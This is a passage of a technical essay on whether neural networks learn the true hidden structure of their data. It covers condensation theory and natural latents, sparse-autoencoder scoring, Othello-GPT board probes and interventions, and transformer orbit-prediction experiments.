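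Another objection is that natural latents depend on the predictor's limits as well as on the environment. If the temperature of the gas was once uneven, the exact positions and velocities of its molecules retain traces of that history. A being with unlimited computing power could use those traces to find correlations between distant chunks that the temperature doesn't explain. Ordinary observers can't track them, so for these observers the chunks are independent given the temperature. A much more capable system might therefore not share our natural latents.

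Everyday concepts are also hard to treat as single natural latents. People belong to groups, such as children or speakers of the same language, whose members resemble one another in ways that other people don't. A latent that makes people independent of one another would have to describe all such groups, which is far more than the ordinary concept of a human being contains. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that concepts such as cars and trees are more complicated than single natural latents, and proposes to build them from several latents, each natural over some variables once the other latents are known.

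Even three documents may have no single natural latent. Suppose the same author wrote all three, and the first two are about the same topic. The author's style is redundant across all three, but it doesn't mediate between them, because the first two also share a topic. Style and topic together mediate, but they aren't redundant, because the third document doesn't reveal the topic of the first two. Modelling data like these requires a way to organise several latents, each shared by a different group of observables.

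## Condensation: organising many latent variables at once

A sensible arrangement for the three documents by one author would store the style once for all three, the topic once for the first two, and everything else with the document it belongs to. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) gives a way to score such arrangements. Its main result is that if two people's arrangements score well enough, each can translate the other's latents into their own.

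### Storing information to answer questions

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors bring questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer. After a visitor has asked all their questions, the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with at least one of them. The only quantity to minimise is the amount of text fetched.

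Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook contains its own chapter on them, a visitor who asks about both subjects has to read that chapter twice. If one notebook covers everything, every visitor has to read all of it. Visitors read the least when differential equations have a separate notebook, labelled with both subjects.

Ordinary compression aims to minimise the total length of the stored data. Shannon proved that a code's average length can't be less than the entropy of the data, and modern codes get extremely close to this limit. But someone who compresses a birdwatching diary this way must usually decode all of it to look up one visit. Condensation ignores the total length and counts only what we must read to answer a question. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls the resulting property local relevance, because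 a small part of the store is enough to answer a typical question.

### The latents and their score

A condensation has one latent for every non-empty subset of the observables. That subset, called the latent's scope, contains the observables that the latent helps to rebuild. Most latents are usually constant and can be ignored. The only strict rule is that the latents whose scope includes an observable must together determine it.

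To answer a question about a set *A* of observables, we read every latent whose scope overlaps *A*. The conditioned score is

score(*A*) = Σ H(*Y*_S | latents above *Y*_S),

where the sum covers every scope *S* that overlaps *A*, and the latents above *Y*_S are those whose scope contains all of *S* and more. We always read those latents too, so *Y*_S costs only what it adds to them. In the same way, a notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the clerk has also fetched the one on differential equations. (Eisenstat's simple score leaves out this discount and adds up the separate entropies.)

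*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens is then one of two words from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The example has four bits in total, one shared bit for the topic and one private bit per token. The table gives the score in bits for several arrangements.

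| Arrangement | Any one token | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic stored for all three tokens | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each token stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored for tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything in one code | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy of the tokens | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If the topic's scope includes only tokens 2 and 3, token 1 needs its own copy of the topic. Answering any question about token 1 and another token then requires reading the topic twice.

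The score is never lower than the entropy in the last row. If we list the latents that a question requires, with larger scopes first, then by the chain rule their joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given all the earlier ones. The score uses each latent's entropy given only some of the earlier ones, those above it. Conditioning on fewer variables never lowers entropy, so the score is at least as large as the joint entropy. The latents also determine the observables in the question, so their joint entropy is at least H(*X*_A).

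### When a perfect condensation exists

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the entropy for every question. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the gap between them into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

score(*A*) − H(*X*_A) = H(latents read | *X*_A) + *D*(*A*).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains about the latents once we know the observables in the question. The second, *D*(*A*), is the KL divergence between the latents' true joint distribution and one in which each latent depends only on those above it.

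Both parts must be zero in a perfect condensation. This gives the conditions in Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10:

- Any single observable in a latent's scope determines that latent.
- Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of all the others except those below it.

One question about each observable tests the first condition, and one question about all of them together tests the second. So for *n* observables, *n* + 1 questions are enough to check that a condensation is perfect.

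The first condition is strict. Suppose we draw a coin from the bag in account A, where half the coins have probability 0.2 of heads and half have 0.8, and flip it three times.

| | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of coin stored for all three flips | 1.72 | 2.44 | 3.17 |
| Each flip stored by itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1.90 | 2.76 |

The arrangement that includes the true latent, the kind of coin, gets a worse score than the one that leaves it out. A single flip gives little information about the coin, so reading the coin's kind to answer a question about one flip is mostly wasted. No perfect condensation of these flips exists. But if each observable is a batch of 20 flips, storing the kind of coin brings every score within 0.006 bits of the minimum.

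### Why two perfect condensations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. A cone is a latent together with all the latents above it. By Theorem 5.15, Alice's and Bob's cones for any given scope are functions of each other.

The proof can use the earlier result that a mediator determines every redundant variable. We start with the scope {1, 2}. *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's cone, so her cone is redundant across them. Bob's cone mediates between them, because his other latents for *X*₁ are independent of his other latents for *X*₂ given his cone. Alice's cone is therefore a function of Bob's. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Bob's cone is a function of Alice's.

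For the scope {1, 2, 3}, Alice's cone is part of her cone for {1, 2}, so it is a function of Bob's cone for {1, 2}. It is also a function of *X*₃. Bob's cone for {1, 2, 3} mediates between his cone for {1, 2} and *X*₃, so it determines Alice's cone for {1, 2, 3}. Larger scopes need more steps of the same kind.

Alice and Bob may still disagree about a single latent. Suppose the three documents share a style, plain or ornate, and the first two also share a topic, cooking or sport. Alice's latent for the first two documents is their topic. Bob's has one value for plain cooking or ornate sport, and another for ornate cooking or plain sport. Both condensations can be perfect. Bob's latent reveals the topic only when combined with the style, so a researcher who looked for the topic in Bob's latent alone would miss it.

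The agreement also holds approximately. If neither person's score exceeds the entropy by more than *ε* bits on any question, repeating the argument above with errors gives

H(Alice's cone | Bob's cone) ≤ (2*k* − 1)*ε*

for a scope of *k* observables. With three observables and gaps of 0.01 bits, Bob's cone leaves at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 is more general because it can compare Alice's cone with a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents, in case he has stored part of the same information under a neighbouring scope. The bound is the uncertainty about Alice's latents that remains once the relevant observables are known, plus any dependence between Bob's latents that their shared latents don't explain.

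### Points in clusters

The theory applies naturally to clusters. Suppose we have a sequence of 36 points in the plane, in four clusters of nine. The clusters form two groups, and those in the same group are close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. We know which cluster each point belongs to, but not where the clusters are or what shape they have.

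There are three common ways to model such data. An autoregressive model generates each point from the earlier ones, so the new information in each point also affects all the later points. A single-vector model, such as a variational autoencoder, generates all the points from one random vector. A hierarchical model has a latent for the shape (with all 36 points in its scope), one for each group's centre, one for each cluster's centre, and separate noise for each point.

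To get simple numbers, assume that the shape contains 1.6 bits, each group's centre 4 bits, each cluster's centre another 3 bits, and each point's noise 2 bits. Also assume that any point reveals all the latents above it. This gives the following scores.

| Question | Entropy | Autoregressive | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 10.6 | 10.6 | 93.6 | 10.6 |
| Last point | 10.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 10.6 |
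| Last cluster | 26.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 26.6 |
| All 36 points | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |

In a more realistic simulation, a single point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre and little information about its shape. The hierarchical model is then close to, but not at, the minimum for most questions.

Language models generate text autoregressively, so the first and last rows matter for them. The autoregressive arrangement is perfect for every question about the first *t* tokens, even if it does badly on other questions. A network can therefore have the lowest possible next-token loss without organising its information into a good condensation. We need a further reason to expect a good condensation, such as limited capacity or a training method that favours simple structures.

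### Condensations and natural latents

A natural latent is a special case of a condensation. Suppose Λ is a natural latent over *n* observables, with mediation and redundancy errors of at most *ε*. (With more than two observables, the mediation error is Σ H(*X*ᵢ | Λ) − H(*X* | Λ), where *X* stands for all of them.) Store Λ with all the observables in its scope, store each observable by itself, and leave the other latents constant. The score of a question *A* is then

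H(Λ) + Σ H(*X*ᵢ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ, *X*_A) + *ε* ≤ H(*X*_A) + 2*ε*,

where the sum is over the observables in *A*. The first step uses mediation and the second uses redundancy. The earlier theorem that two natural latents determine each other thus follows from the agreement of condensations.

In the other direction, if a condensation's scores are all within *ε* of the minimum, the latents with more than one observable in their scope together mediate between the observables with an error of at most *ε*. They may not be strictly redundant, because one observable needn't reveal all of them, but any *n* − 1 observables determine them up to *ε*. For the three documents, these latents are style and topic, and any two documents reveal both.

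A strict natural latent needs one more condition, which is that the latent with all the observables in its scope leaves at most *δ* bits of uncertainty about the rest of the collection. That latent is then a natural latent, with a redundancy error of at most *ε* and a mediation error of at most *ε* + *nδ*. The three documents don't meet this condition, because the style doesn't determine the topic. But the result also applies to any subset of the observables, so the style is a natural latent for documents 1 and 3, and the style and topic together are one for documents 1 and 2.

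### Looser kinds of agreement

Forty separate flips of a coin from the bag fall far short of a perfect condensation, but any 20 of them almost always reveal the kind of coin. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser requirement, almost perfect condensation, to include such cases. It limits the number of latents and requires them to be nearly independent given the ones they share. A question has to reveal a latent's cone only if the question includes more than *r* of the observables in the latent's scope. The flips meet this requirement with *r* = 19.

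*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that if every score is close to the minimum, the independence and reconstruction conditions both hold. Low scores are the more demanding requirement, because the converse needs the stronger assumption that observables can reveal a latent even when the question includes few of the observables in that latent's scope.

Eisenstat expects the latents of two almost perfect condensations to match one to one if the scopes differ enough from one another. Without that separation, a small set of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's. He says theorems like these can be proved, but he wants better examples of where they apply. One of his examples has many dice of unknown bias, and each observable is the sum of rolls of two of them. Every die must contribute to many observables, and no two dice can contribute to nearly the same set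 of observables.

Photographs are harder, partly because many pixels close together may reveal less about a region's shape than the same number spread out. Counting pixels is therefore a poor test of whether a question reveals the shape. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a geometric condition, such as requiring every part of the region to have a pixel from the question nearby. It is also hard to separate the latents for objects of similar sizes, such as a tree and a branch that makes up much of it. We can infer a tree's overall shape without looking at any particular branch if the branches are small, but not if one branch is that large.

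Two people's latents might agree in a weaker sense, without matching one to one. Suppose one person summarises a random walk by its position at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while another uses slightly different times. A few of one person's finer latents then determine each of the other's positions fairly well.

### Objections from real data

It is unclear how much natural data has a good condensation. A perfect condensation contains an exact natural latent between every pair of observables, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that even an approximate natural latent does not always exist. Demski also notes that the minimum score is not always achievable.

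The search also takes a lot of computation, because n tokens have 2ⁿ − 1 possible scopes, which is 255 for eight tokens and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Eisenstat's theorems describe a good arrangement but give no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner suggests considering only scopes that are grammatical units, such as noun phrases and clauses. This would reduce the search, but only by assuming part of the structure that the theory is supposed to reveal.

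How well the data condense also depends on the choice of observables. The 40 flips have a nearly perfect condensation as two batches of 20 but not as single flips. Demski prefers to think of the observables as questions of interest, since dividing the world into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. On this reading, Alice and Bob agree about latents only after they agree on what they want to know. This seriously limits applying the theory to a person and a network, because the theory doesn't explain where their shared questions come from.

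No one knows the true joint distribution of natural text or images. An alternative version of condensation uses the length of computer programs instead of entropy, so it can score a single dataset. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* lets a main program call on a list of strings, and scores a question by the total length of the program and strings needed to reproduce the relevant data. For an image of two red squares on black, a good condensation might have the main program, a string for the idea of a red square, and a string for each square. Reproducing either square takes the main program, the shared string and that square's own string. Their total length is nearly optimal for the whole square but wasteful for a single pixel of it, which also requires all three.

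Gillen describes a flaw in this version. Storing a bit separately takes at least 1 bit, even if its entropy is lower. In a random string of 1,000 bits with 70 per cent ones, each bit has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, so storing them separately takes at least 1,000 bits instead of about 881. Ignoring the bias towards ones, or storing the bits in groups, therefore improves the score. In a possible solution, which Gillen attributes to Eisenstat, the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings, so that a likely string can take up less than a bit.

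### Scores for features of trained networks

Kirchner has applied the score to trained networks, and knows of no earlier attempt to do so. He first trained a four-layer transformer on the animals and tools data. A linear probe recovered the topic perfectly, but a probe doesn't give the topic's scope, so Kirchner tried two ways to find it. The first was to check which tokens have mutual information with the topic. All three do, which gives the correct scope. The second was to delete the topic from the activations and see which predictions got worse. Only the predictions for tokens 2 and 3 did, because the network predicts token 1 before it receives any evidence about the topic. The second method therefore gives the wrong scope, which produces the higher scores in the third row of the first table.

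He then compared sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and with random directions. He applied a threshold to turn each feature into a yes-or-no variable, used mutual information to find its scope, and kept the most informative features. Each token was also available in full, so the features could improve the score only by capturing what tokens share.

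The artificial test data had eight tokens and seven shared yes-or-no variables, each true 15 per cent of the time. The autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the improvement possible with the true variables, well ahead of the other methods. It did best with a threshold that made features active 15 per cent of the time, although Kirchner had not given it that figure. On eight-word openings from TinyStories, the autoencoder again beat PCA, which beat random directions, for both a small transformer and GPT-2 small. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

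PCA scored higher than the autoencoder on a different task, in which GPT-2 small read five random words and then the first word again. The variable to recover was which of 50 possible words came first. The autoencoder's features each picked out one word, so four of them together contain only about 0.56 bits. PCA's features each covered about a fifth of the words, so four together can contain up to 2.9 bits. With eight possible words, PCA's advantage was smaller. The score depends on whether a method's features have the same form as the shared variable, so it is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show which features the network uses.

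On random 12-token passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner doesn't conclude from this that ordinary text has no shared concepts, because the seventh token of one passage has no special relation to the seventh token of another. Token positions are therefore poor observables for such text. The TinyStories result depends on every passage starting at the beginning of a story.

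These experiments don't test the agreement theorem. Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting weights and checking whether their features agree as the theorem predicts. The test should compare cones rather than single features, since two autoencoders can divide the same information differently. It would also need scores close to the minimum, because the theorem allows more disagreement the further the scores are from the minimum.

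## Orbits and board games: does accurate prediction show that the hidden state was learned?

A program can compute the true hidden state of a board game or planetary orbit at every step, unlike that of ordinary text. Researchers can then train a network on the moves or positions alone and compare what it learned with the true state. The networks in these experiments predict almost perfectly, but researchers still disagree about whether the networks learned the state.

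### A transformer trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records only the square played on each turn, so the state of the board is a latent variable.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another transformer without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The second transformer's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

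They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the layers.

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board on its own rather than read it from the network's activations. The probe's result on the untrained network makes this less likely, because that network's activations also carry traces of the moves, yet the probe recovered the board poorly from them.

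*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board is linearly decodable after all if the probe classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, with +1 for black. If *m* and *t* each have their own direction, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't compute the colour from them because no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product.

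*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison on Li and colleagues' transformer. A linear probe is 74.5 per cent accurate when the labels are black and white, and 98.6 per cent accurate when they are mine and yours. The paper compares both scores with a baseline that records where each player placed discs but never flips any. Judging by its figures, this baseline is about 80 per cent accurate. The black-and-white probe does worse, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine-and-yours probe recovers 92 per cent of the accuracy that tracking flips would add to the baseline.

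These results show that the board is decodable. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in five successive layers until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 edits, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edits. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Such boards can't have occurred in training, so this is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

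Simpler edits also work. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on games with different rules and changes their internal representation of the board by adding a linear probe's weights to the activations. A probe trained on one game can steer the predictions for another game nearly as well as that game's own probe, even when the two probes' weights are only moderately similar.

All these tests use the task the network was trained on, so they don't show whether the network would rely on the board when learning something new.

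### Predicting orbits without the force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested reliance with a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits. Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those shapes by a force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the transformer would learn anything like Newton's account.

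They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than a baseline that predicts no movement.

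A predictor can do well on orbits without representing a force. On a circular orbit around the origin, for example, each coordinate follows

next = 2 cos *θ* × current − previous,

where *θ* is the angle the planet travels in one step. The predictor can estimate cos *θ* from earlier positions and continue round the circle.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when data are limited. Vafa and colleagues measure it by fine-tuning the network (training it further) on a small new dataset and examining how it extrapolates.

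Suppose a walker starts at the leftmost of five positions, and each token moves it one step left, one step right or not at all. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. Now give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. If the network relies on the position, it should give those two sequences the same label. Over many random labellings, the probe measures two quantities:

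- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish states.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The labels were linear functions of this state. The team compared the network's extrapolations with those of a model that received the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

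They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of two-body systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits the predictions, on five samples.

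| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to predictions from a simple model that received the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, so the formulas probably differ because none fits well. For example, if *m*₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulation, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet. The results are good evidence that the network didn't extrapolate by Newton's law, but they don't show that it had learned five other laws.

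Another difficulty is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the training data contain little information about *m*₁. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two of the true forces from each test system, which are enough to work out *m*₁*m*₂ if the network uses the inverse-square law. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses visibly affect the motion. The recovered formula, *m*₁/e^*r*, was still wrong.

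### New tasks on the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to the walker and to Othello, using several kinds of network. The table gives their results for transformers. The "untrained" network learned the new tasks from random starting weights.

| | Untrained | Trained on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: respecting state | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Walker: distinguishing state | 0.74 | 0.68 |
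| Othello: respecting state | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Othello: distinguishing state | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello: accuracy at telling which colour has more discs | 75% | 96% |

Training on Othello moves didn't improve the probe's scores, but it helped a great deal with an ordinary question about the board. The random labels may explain the difference. Two boards that differ by one disc often have different random labels, but a network that represents the board square by square would tend to produce similar outputs for them, which lowers its score for distinguishing state. The same network could fairly easily compare numbers of discs. The low score for distinguishing state is therefore weak evidence against reliance on the board. The score for respecting state is stronger evidence, because the order of the moves shouldn't matter once they lead to the same board.

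Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits Hong's point that next-token training requires only a latent that determines the next token. But boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could explain the lower score for those boards.

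### Why the identifiability theorems still hold

The identifiability theorems concern optimal predictors on the full data distribution, and they allow the latents to be re-encoded. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a planet are re-encodings of each other. One uses the orbit's shape, its period and the planet's place on it, while the other uses the planet's position, its velocity and the star's mass. Both determine the whole future path. In Kepler's terms, the force per unit of the planet's mass is

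4π²*a*³/(*T*²*r*²),

where *a* is half the orbit's longest diameter and *T* is the period. A network that stores *a*, *T* and *r* has all the information needed to compute the force. But the formula is nonlinear, and a network fine-tuned on a few examples may not find it.

By the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, if two models make identical predictions, their last-layer representations can differ only by a linear re-encoding. The theorem doesn't compare a model with the truth, and it doesn't cover earlier layers. Orbits are nearly deterministic, so an accurate model puts almost all its probability on a few bins. As the circle of token vectors showed, two such models can have very similar predictions even when their representations aren't close to linearly related.

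The inductive bias probe measures what a network easily learns next. That depends on how the network stores the state, on its architecture, and on how researchers fine-tune it. A network can therefore contain all the information that a theorem requires and still fail the probe.

### Did fine-tuning damage the network?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) replicated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe for the force without changing the network. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 0.05. Full fine-tuning mostly altered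 the deeper layers and made speed and distance harder to decode there.

Internò and colleagues blame the failure to recover Newton's law on narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation applies to Vafa and colleagues' test on our solar system, but not to their larger test, which included many different stars and also failed. The linear probe had 10,000 training examples, so some of its advantage may come from more varied data.

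The recovered physics is only approximate. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave 0.1/*r*² plus a term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The inverse-square part contains neither mass, although Newton's law multiplies it by both. In one of the simpler candidate formulas, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), the force grows with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus.

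Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe for energy had a correlation of at most about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. The networks must have learned much of this during fine-tuning, so success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that they already knew it.

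Internò and colleagues show that a standard transformer contains linearly decodable information about the force, but not that the network uses this information or would use it in a new task.

### Tokens, context length and scale

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the failure partly on the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. When Liu and colleagues drew a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it appeared as four blurred clouds.

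Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates but found bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that small errors in continuous predictions build up quickly from step to step. They fixed this by adding noise to the earlier positions during training, and continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins.

Even so, the network didn't represent the force precisely until they also limited how many past positions it could use.

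| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Prediction error | Higher | Lower |

With a long context, the network represented Kepler's ellipse more accurately than Newton's force, and it predicted better than with a short context. Liu and colleagues suggest that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error in this experiment would therefore mean choosing the one that represented the force less well.

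Part of the high score for the force is nearly automatic. For a short time step *h*,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + *h*² × acceleration.

The acceleration is therefore close to a linear combination of three positions. If a network's activations contain the two latest positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can recover the components of the force, whether or not the network computed the force first.

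The short context also works only because all the planets in this simulation orbit the same star. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions aren't enough to determine the mass, so a network given only two couldn't predict the third accurately.

A larger network might do better, but there is little evidence for this yet. In small tests with bins, Liu and colleagues found that making the token vectors longer than about 8 numbers hardly helped, while using fewer bins helped a lot. Vafa and colleagues also tested three much larger language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and 10 values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Newer models have since replaced all three, so this is weak evidence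 about current ones.

### How the conclusion stands

Accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a network relies on the true state. In Othello, the board can be decoded from the network, and the network uses it to choose legal moves, but the evidence that it relies on the board in new tasks is mixed. For orbits, later experiments made the force decodable, but none showed that a network used it or relied on it. Vafa and colleagues' negative result therefore still holds for the network and fine-tuning methods they tested, although it doesn't show that the network lacked the information.

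An intervention like the one in Othello would be a useful next step. Researchers could change the force represented inside Liu and colleagues' network and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires. They could then test the network on new tasks, such as systems with a different star, without retraining all of it.

Another approach, proposed in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), is to train a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token, so that each state contains everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. Even if this works, the state could still take Kepler's form rather than Newton's, since either is enough to predict the rest of the orbit.
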